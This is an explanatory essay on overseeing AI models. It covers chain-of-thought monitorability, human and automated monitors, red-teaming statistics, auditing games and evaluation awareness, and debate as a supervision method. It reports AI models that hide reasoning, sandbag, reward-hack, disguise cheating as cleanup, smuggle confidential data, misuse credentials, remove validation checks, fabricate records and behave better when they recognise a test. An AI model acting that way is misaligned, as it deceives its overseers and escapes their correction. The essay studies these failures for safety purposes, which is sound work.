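Researchers who show that a model has one of these properties sometimes write as if they had shown another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that each claim needs its own evidence. It also points out that many people never see the raw text, because companies often release a summary instead. A summary may leave out the hesitations and changes of mind that a monitor could use to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

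Models' raw reasoning is still mostly legible, though it's getting harder to read. When OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations" alongside the originals (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors and used more phrases with unclear meaning, but that a reader could generally understand its reasoning.

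### Reading for causes

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. To establish the correct answers, they deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model generate the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence counted as a cause. They switched off the randomness in the model's wording so that only the deletion could make a difference. A second model scored the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and excluded the cases in between.

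Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, produced the reasoning while working through 15 school arithmetic problems that both could solve. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about it. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target sentence. It also showed how the target sentence would begin if the causal sentence were missing.

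One problem concerns James, who runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates, slightly shortened, are:

- A: James is doing sprints, right?
- B: The problem gives three sprints, three times a week, of 60 metres each.
- C: Let me break this down step by step.
- D: Let's understand the components here.

The correct answer is C, although B seems the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target sentence repeats. Without C, the model moved on to something else, beginning "So first, maybe I should find". Without B, it still wrote that each sprint was 60 metres, presumably because the problem itself gave the distance.

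Participants chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference. On 25 questions, half of the total, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was usually wrong. The paper's abstract gives its accuracy as 42%, while the results section gives 40%. The correct figure must be 40%, which is ten of the 25 questions, because 42% would not be a whole number of questions.

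Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. A score below chance suggests that readers made a consistent mistake with Qwen3's text rather than guessing. They seem to have applied a rule that works for human writing, such as looking for the sentence that contains the relevant fact, and so chose the wrong sentence.

A sceptic could fairly object to the definition of a cause behind this result. Deleting one copy of a fact that appears twice may change nothing, even if the model relied on that fact, because the other copy remains. Deleting "let me break this down" may change the order in which the model presents its working without affecting the answer. A reader who chose B had correctly identified what justifies the target sentence but had failed to predict how an edit would change the model's output, which is a different skill that nobody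 had taught her.

The test also covered easy arithmetic and two open models from 2025. It did not measure whether people can spot misconduct. A monitor can check whether a coding model altered its tests without working out which sentence in its reasoning led to which, but a forum that wants to know why the model altered them has to work that out. If an executive reads a court a passage from a chain of thought and says it explains the decision, the court has good reason to ask for an experiment, such as running the model again without the alleged reason.

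### Reading for errors

People do better when they only have to notice that something is wrong, though they still miss a lot. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers one case, made up of a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had planted one flaw by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

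Workers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts, so they probably flagged some of the flawed texts without spotting the actual flaw. Missing steps are a particular worry because they were also the most common flaw in the unedited explanations that the researchers examined from six models.

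Readers who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report a flaw, but the correlation was weak (−0.29), and the study does not show that agreement made them careless. They answered the question about errors before rating their agreement, so noticing a flaw may have made them agree less with the verdict. Readers who missed a flaw trusted the verdict almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. That would be a problem for an auditor who expects a model to behave well and reads a plausible account of why it did.

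The evidence on tone is firmer because the researchers assigned tone at random, rewording the texts to sound confident, neutral or hesitant. Workers reported errors in 40.5% of the confident texts, 47% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hesitant ones. Phrases such as "it is evident that" therefore made workers less likely to report errors, even though the phrases added nothing to the argument.

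These were untrained people judging one short text about a moral question. A model wrote the explanations and the researchers edited them, so the texts were tidier than a reasoning model's raw working. A professional auditor would probably find more of the planted flaws but would also have far more to read. The 13 chains of thought examined in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) contained 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each.

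Before building a tool to help with this, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. The users read an example containing errors, tried to find them and described their difficulties. Many complained that the models' reasoning was too long, repetitive and badly organised. Several could not trace a conclusion to its premises after the model had backtracked and corrected itself. Chen and colleagues call this cognitive overload, but they did not measure it. The nine users' accounts of their own experience are useful for designing a tool, but they are not enough to establish how much length harms accuracy.

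Their tool marks suspicious steps and draws lines from each one to the steps that depend on it. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but there was no comparison group reading the plain text. One participant used it on a baseball question and saw that the model had recalled a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps treated the number as fact, though the model had not checked it. He might have found this by reading the whole text, but the tool led him from the wrong answer back to the doubtful step.

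### People compared with automated monitors

An automated monitor, usually another language model, can read every chain of thought a company's systems produce, which no human staff could do. It is less clear whether the monitor reads any given text better than a person does.

Park and colleagues gave the same flawed texts to six models. Depending on the model, the models caught 70 to 94% of the contradictions, 50 to 88% of the invented details and 30 to 68% of the missing steps. The best models comfortably outperformed the online workers, but the worst did not. Replacing a general request to look for errors with a prompt that described the kinds of error raised detection of missing steps from 31% to 79%, with no increase in false alarms. The workers had received only the general request, so better instructions may explain part of the models' advantage.

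Automated readers had more trouble with longer texts. Chen and colleagues had ten people, nearly all doctoral students, label the errors in their 13 chains of thought, then asked GPT-5 to find those errors. It found about two-thirds, but more than half of the sentences it flagged contained no error. With a different prompt, it found 4%. The researchers' own tool found 80%, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms.

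Li and colleagues found a case in which people did clearly better than a jury of models. A model had examined code for security flaws, and three OpenAI models judged whether its analysis was correct. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, but it matched the human labels only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Two human annotators with the same material agreed with each other moderately, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with each of them was about 0.15.

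In one of these cases, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program underestimate how much memory it needed, so the text would overflow. All three jurors accepted this, apparently because the explanation was fluent and used the right vocabulary. Both human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so nothing overflows.

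On this evidence, automated monitors are better at searching all the material than at judging what they find. It therefore makes sense to have them search, with precise instructions about what to look for, and to have people who know the subject check the results. This requires enough qualified people, and they would soon tire of checking if seven in ten of a monitor's alarms were false.

### Reasons the model leaves out

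Even a careful reader can't find an influence that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested whether models mention everything that influenced them. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the model acknowledged this in its chain of thought. Often it did not, and gave other reasoning for the same answer.

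A hint test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Davies and Bearman describe two others. In the first, the model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words don't reflect the computation they support. Researchers can test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer gets worse in the way the text would suggest. In the second, the model hides information in its choice of words, which is a form of steganography. Researchers can paraphrase the reasoning to test for this. If the meaning stays the same but performance drops, the exact wording carried information that a reader could not see. None of the three leading developers reports a full set of these tests.

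Hints are unusual as evidence because following one takes hardly any thought, so a model has little need to write about it. Elaborate sabotage might be different, because the model would have to work out what to do. People who defend monitoring models' reasoning rely heavily on this difference.

### Why monitors read it anyway

About 40 researchers, including people from several rival AI companies, made the best-known case for monitoring written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). A language model does limited computation for each piece of text it writes. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. A harmful plan that needs many steps should therefore leave some of them in the text. The researchers called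 this opportunity for monitoring fragile because developers could easily destroy it by building models that do more of their reasoning internally, or by penalising models for writing about bad intentions. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties can teach a model to hide an intention instead of giving it up.

This argument requires only that the chain of thought contain enough for a monitor to notice the conduct in question, a property researchers call monitorability. The chain of thought can meet this requirement without being complete or perfectly faithful.

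OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduces three kinds of test for measuring monitorability. In each, one model does a task and a second model answers a question about what the first one did.

- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
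- Process: the task can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- Outcome-property: the researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero. For instance, a monitor that caught 80% of the cheating and cleared 90% of the honest work would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

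OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) varied what the monitor could see and reported that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Longer chains of thought were also generally easier to monitor, which is reassuring for the argument about long plans. The comparison with actions and outputs alone is essential because a monitor can succeed without needing the reasoning. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well.

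Davies and Bearman also report OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of reasoning would likely have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, had the system been running at the time. OpenAI was judging its own safeguard after the event. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants monitorability treated as a key metric in decisions about developing and deploying models, according to its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

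### Less to read in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. The decrease appeared in ordinary tests, in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. In other tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, and the model sometimes succeeded.

Most of the decline in the ordinary tests came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, much but not all of the gap closed. In one test about health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a medical rationale that appeared independent of that opinion. Anthropic had found the same failure with hints, but here it could affect a patient. In a coding test, Astra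 tended to describe a cheating workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing a rule.

Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in one exercise both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as easier to monitor partly because it hid them clumsily. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

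Astra can also do more without writing anything down. AISI tested models on competition mathematics without written reasoning, and measured how long a person would need for the problems that a model gets right half the time. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examined the same ability across 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other fields. It found that the time had been doubling roughly every year, and its median forecast was that it might pass 25 minutes by 2030. The two measurements use different tasks, and AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of its problems in training. Even so, an increase of more than eightfold from one model to the next is much larger than a yearly doubling. It also directly weakens Korbak's argument, since a model that can work out a plan internally need not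 write it down.

AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it had limited time. It did find that on some long simulated cyberattack tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected to receive were missing, which would leave an outside monitor with very little to read.

The cause of the change is unsettled. Davies and Bearman mention press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that Astra uses a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning internally. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train Astra on the content of its reasoning, and quite confident that the design does not explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes. A new design does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a related model that produces text quite differently, and found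 the two about equally monitorable, although the new one wrote less.

Other developers reported milder versions of the problem. According to Davies and Bearman, by mid-October Google DeepMind had described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. Anthropic's internal tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. Readers cannot tell from these reports which company's models are easiest to monitor, because each company uses its own tests and outsiders can rarely repeat them. Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators or another independent body to be given deeper access and make the comparison.

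OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the results "underscore the importance" of finding ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The company also said it would not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The system card does not specify that limit.

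## What red-teaming and audits can and cannot show

If people can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning, they can still give it tasks and watch what it does. Premise 3 of the argument is that hostile testing finds the faults that matter. Testers have found plenty of faults, but it is much harder to say what they have learned when they find none, especially once models can recognise a test.

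### Four ways to check a model

Testing, red-teaming and auditing are ways to answer different questions, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds.

- Benchmark testing measures how well the agent does on a fixed set of cases. The shop might run it on 1,000 old refund requests and compare its score with the previous version's.
- Red-teaming is a search for ways to make the agent fail. Hired attackers might try to talk it into paying refunds that the shop doesn't owe.
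- A compliance audit establishes whether the shop followed the rules. The auditor might check that it ran the tests its own policy requires and that a manager approved the results.
- An open-ended alignment audit is a search for harmful tendencies that nobody has specified in advance. Investigators might discover that the agent turns down more customers who write in poor English.

The agent could score 99% on the benchmark and still fail against the first determined attacker. The shop could also pass its compliance audit with a dangerous agent if the shop's own policy required too little.

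In the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for staff who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security later adopted the term. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on work at Microsoft, says red-teaming aims to go beyond model benchmarks by imitating real attacks on the whole product. Feffer and colleagues also cite a warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may reduce what people disclose about weaknesses. This makes sense, since an engineer who would show a red team where to attack has less reason to help an auditor who will mark the company down for the weaknesses found.

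### How much a clean result proves

One failure proves a fault, whereas a clean run only puts a ceiling on how often the fault might occur.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures, testers set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

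If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but testers cannot determine that from these trials. To lower the upper bound to ten failures in ten million uses, they would need three million trials without a failure.

Even this bound holds only if the test cases resemble a random sample of real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. A random sample can also miss a fault that appears only in a rare situation. If that situation makes up one use in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of not including it, but ten million uses would include it about 1,000 times.

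Red teams deliberately look for the worst cases instead of sampling at random, so they usually see more failures than ordinary users would. OpenAI warns readers not to treat the error rates from its tests of GPT-6 Astra as representative of normal use, since it built many of those tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Without random sampling, a red team that finds no failures cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Readers can only judge its result by the team's skill, time and access.

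An average failure rate is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, because an attacker who fails can try again. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 19% of the time, and 1,000 attempts 88% of the time. At the old rate, 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once 98% of the time, so the improvement is large, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker. Real attackers also learn from their failures, though the company may notice them and close their accounts. In a separate test of repeated attacks, OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists every one.

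### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can't measure how good auditors are unless they know the right answer. In an auditing game, one team therefore plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In an influential 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

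That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and people who have seen the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run as often as they liked. They took an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. They used two methods of instilling each behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

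The investigator questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the scores also don't measure how often the investigator would have reported one in a model that had none.

With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied document openings, the audited model continued them, and the investigator read all the results. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the technique.

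Tools that read or alter the model's internal numbers helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they slightly lowered it. With one tool, which pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, the rate fell to 22.3%. Models steered this way often falsely reported faults, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads.

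The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which type it resembles.

These results qualify Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, since a better way of questioning the model helped more than examining its internals. A game that AISI ran with other researchers still gives a reason to want deep access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do, which is called sandbagging. A model that deliberately failed a test of hacking skill, for example, would badly mislead a regulator who relied on the test.

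A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests and three did not, although two of those three had harmless oddities, such as occasionally switching languages. A blue team of about the same size had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and compare each model with a weaker one known to be honest. They could also use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal numbers.

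The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and said they were confident that only one of the five, which was in fact sandbagging, was fit for release. The probes gave somewhat better evidence than the transcripts, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the model they had wrongly endorsed, because its scores jumped after training on a single correct example. They also stopped suspecting one of the innocent models. But they lowered their suspicion of the other sandbagging model, so they finished with two right out of five. Analysis after the game suggested that they would probably have caught this model too, given time to train it on the relevant test.

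Training on one correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was. This uncertainty may not matter much to a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since she can train it this way and use the higher score.

### How realistic the faults are

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model, while a fault that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. But a planted fault may also be harder to find. The sandbagging models didn't need to reason about their strategy, so their chains of thought contained nothing incriminating. Taylor and colleagues think this is closer to what a malicious developer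 would produce than to an accident of training. They add that a model underperforming for reasons of its own might not reveal its abilities after one example.

All the models in these two projects were also far weaker than the systems that companies released in 2026, so neither 58% nor two in five is an estimate of the chance that an audit would find a fault in Astra. The sandbagging game is better evidence about auditors' confidence. The blue team knew that some of the models might be cheating, had the equivalent of four weeks' work by one person, and still recommended the wrong model.

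Auditors do find faults that nobody planted. OpenAI's automated auditors caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way, and fabricating records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). But no one can say how many faults the auditors missed in a real model.

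### Models that recognise a test

Testers infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that inference because the model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as a driver may slow down for speed cameras. If it does, more tests of the same kind will produce more good results without showing how the model behaves in use.

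In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records were tests and which were real conversations. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model scored highest. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not match any company's actual traffic.

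A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, so developers also count how often models mention this unprompted in their chains of thought. Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's comparison of two successive Anthropic models. When AISI asked them after a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the problem was going away.

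Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of interpretability tools they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal numbers. The trained model recognised multiple-choice quizzes much more readily than safety tests, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a model that recognises an alignment audit.

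Anthropic relies on tools of this general sort for its own figures. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

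*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the sibling of Mythos 5.2. Given a task that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. These results fit testers' concern that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested, though the work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

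Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI has drawn on. The study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Statements that they were being tested appeared in the models' output in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

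What the models thought the test was for seems to explain the result. Models that correctly guessed they should respect the warning did so 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions respected it only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The tests only approximately matched real cases, but this was still the right comparison to make, and outsiders could repeat it only with access to a company's usage records.

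Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from clean results more than the evidence from failures. If the model recognised 80% of the 3,000 clean trials as tests, only 600 would be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, or up to 50,000 failures in ten million uses. In practice, testers can't make this correction because they don't know which trials the model recognised.

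A failed test is harder to explain away than a passed one. AISI placed Astra in a simulation of the events behind the summer's break-ins, and the AI newsletter Transformer reports that Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so a defender could say that it would have behaved better in the real world. AISI replies that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they overstepped their instructions. A model that does harm only when it thinks it is in a simulation is therefore still dangerous, because it can mistake the real world for one.

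Transformer quotes Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, as saying that the model was so often aware of being tested that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned. OpenAI had publicised a score of 0.0% on a test that tempted Astra to cheat as its agents had before the Hugging Face break-in. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, was not reassured by such a sudden drop from a high rate to almost zero. He thought it looked as if particular symptoms had been removed while the underlying drives remained. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether he is right, since a model that had really improved would also get 0.0%.

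### Rigour, disclosure and protection for testers

Even before evaluation awareness became a serious problem, critics suspected that companies valued red-teaming mainly because it sounded reassuring. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from the first years of the chatbot boom, including tests at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The organisers often had only a vague idea of what to look for. Some crowdworkers with limited time kept using whatever kind of attack worked easily, so the harder risks may have gone untested. The organisers of only half the exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and one released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

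The paper accepted that red-teaming was useful, but concluded that presenting it as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". It proposed a list of questions for anyone who runs such an exercise: which version of the model the testers examined, what threat they had in mind, what would have counted as success, who sees the report, and who is responsible for fixing the problems it describes. A later critique, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), objects that testers still focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models.

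OpenAI's account of Astra meets some of these demands. It gives confidence intervals for one set of attacks and says that half of those attacks came from an attacker model kept out of training. Six days after the release, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which is a fair summary of the rule of three. These disclosures are useful, but OpenAI decided what to disclose, and it added the caution after customers had begun to use the model.

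Legal requirements could make disclosure depend less on the company's goodwill. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order directing American agencies to develop guidelines for red-teaming, though Feffer and colleagues thought the order's definition of red-teaming was too vague to use in regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Regulators can ask for that documentation, but the law gives the public no general right to read it.

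Testers also need to know that they won't be sued. Embedded evaluators have contracts that set out what they may do, but a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account has much less protection. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which is what a red team does, and a company can close her account before she has finished. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and how far it covers someone testing a chatbot for prejudice or deception rather than for a security flaw is unclear.

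## Why debate between rival critics might favour the truth

Red-teamers have to find a model's faults themselves, which gets harder as models produce work that few people can check. Developers could instead give a second AI system a reason to look for the faults and explain them to a person. Premise 4 of the argument is that when AI critics compete to persuade a judge, the truth has the advantage. Theorists have proved several versions of this claim, but each proof makes assumptions about the critics, the argument or the judge that may not hold in practice.

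### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Alice and Bob see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.

The game is zero-sum: one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so neither benefits from helping the other hide a mistake. Developers would use the results to train the debaters by reinforcement learning. The debaters, Alice and Bob, can be copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate each time.

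Suppose Alice and Bob are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They follow this single line of argument until one of them has no reply, and leave out most of what could be said about either place. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot assess a champion's moves can still count the score at the end.

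The debate proposal from Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat it as a claim to test in each setting, because it may not hold for every kind of question and every judge.

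### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues studied the game mathematically by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square, rather than doubling with every extra symbol. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a practical program.

Working alone, such a judge can answer only questions that are fairly easy to compute. If one adviser supplies an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. With two opposing debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a practical amount of memory, however long the calculation took. One example is working out who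 would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players played perfectly.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. Still, the theorem shows that a judge's weakness does not by itself prevent it from supervising much stronger debaters.

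### Finding one false number among 1,024

A long sum shows how the method works. Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, but Alice claims the total is 50,090, and the list is too long for the judge to add up.

Bob asks Alice for the sums of the two halves of the list, which are really 24,800 and 25,200. The true sums would contradict her total, so she has to misstate at least one, and says 24,800 and 25,290. Bob disputes the second figure and asks her to split that half again. Each time, the judge checks only that the two parts add up to the figure Alice gave before.

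After ten halvings, one number is left. Alice has claimed that the 700th entry is 137, but the judge looks at the list and sees 47. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won, because every half he attacked would have been correct. Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit, which ends with the judge testing one number.

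In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later measured how few bits (ones and zeros) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their procedure, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that step's result and two inputs, which are one bit each. Pointing to one of m steps takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in all.

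The paper says the judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit input, whatever the complexity of the problem. This is slightly overstated, because by the paper's own formula the number grows with the length of the computation, though very slowly, from about 33 bits for a billion steps to about 43 for a trillion. The paper also proves that a judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read hardly helps.

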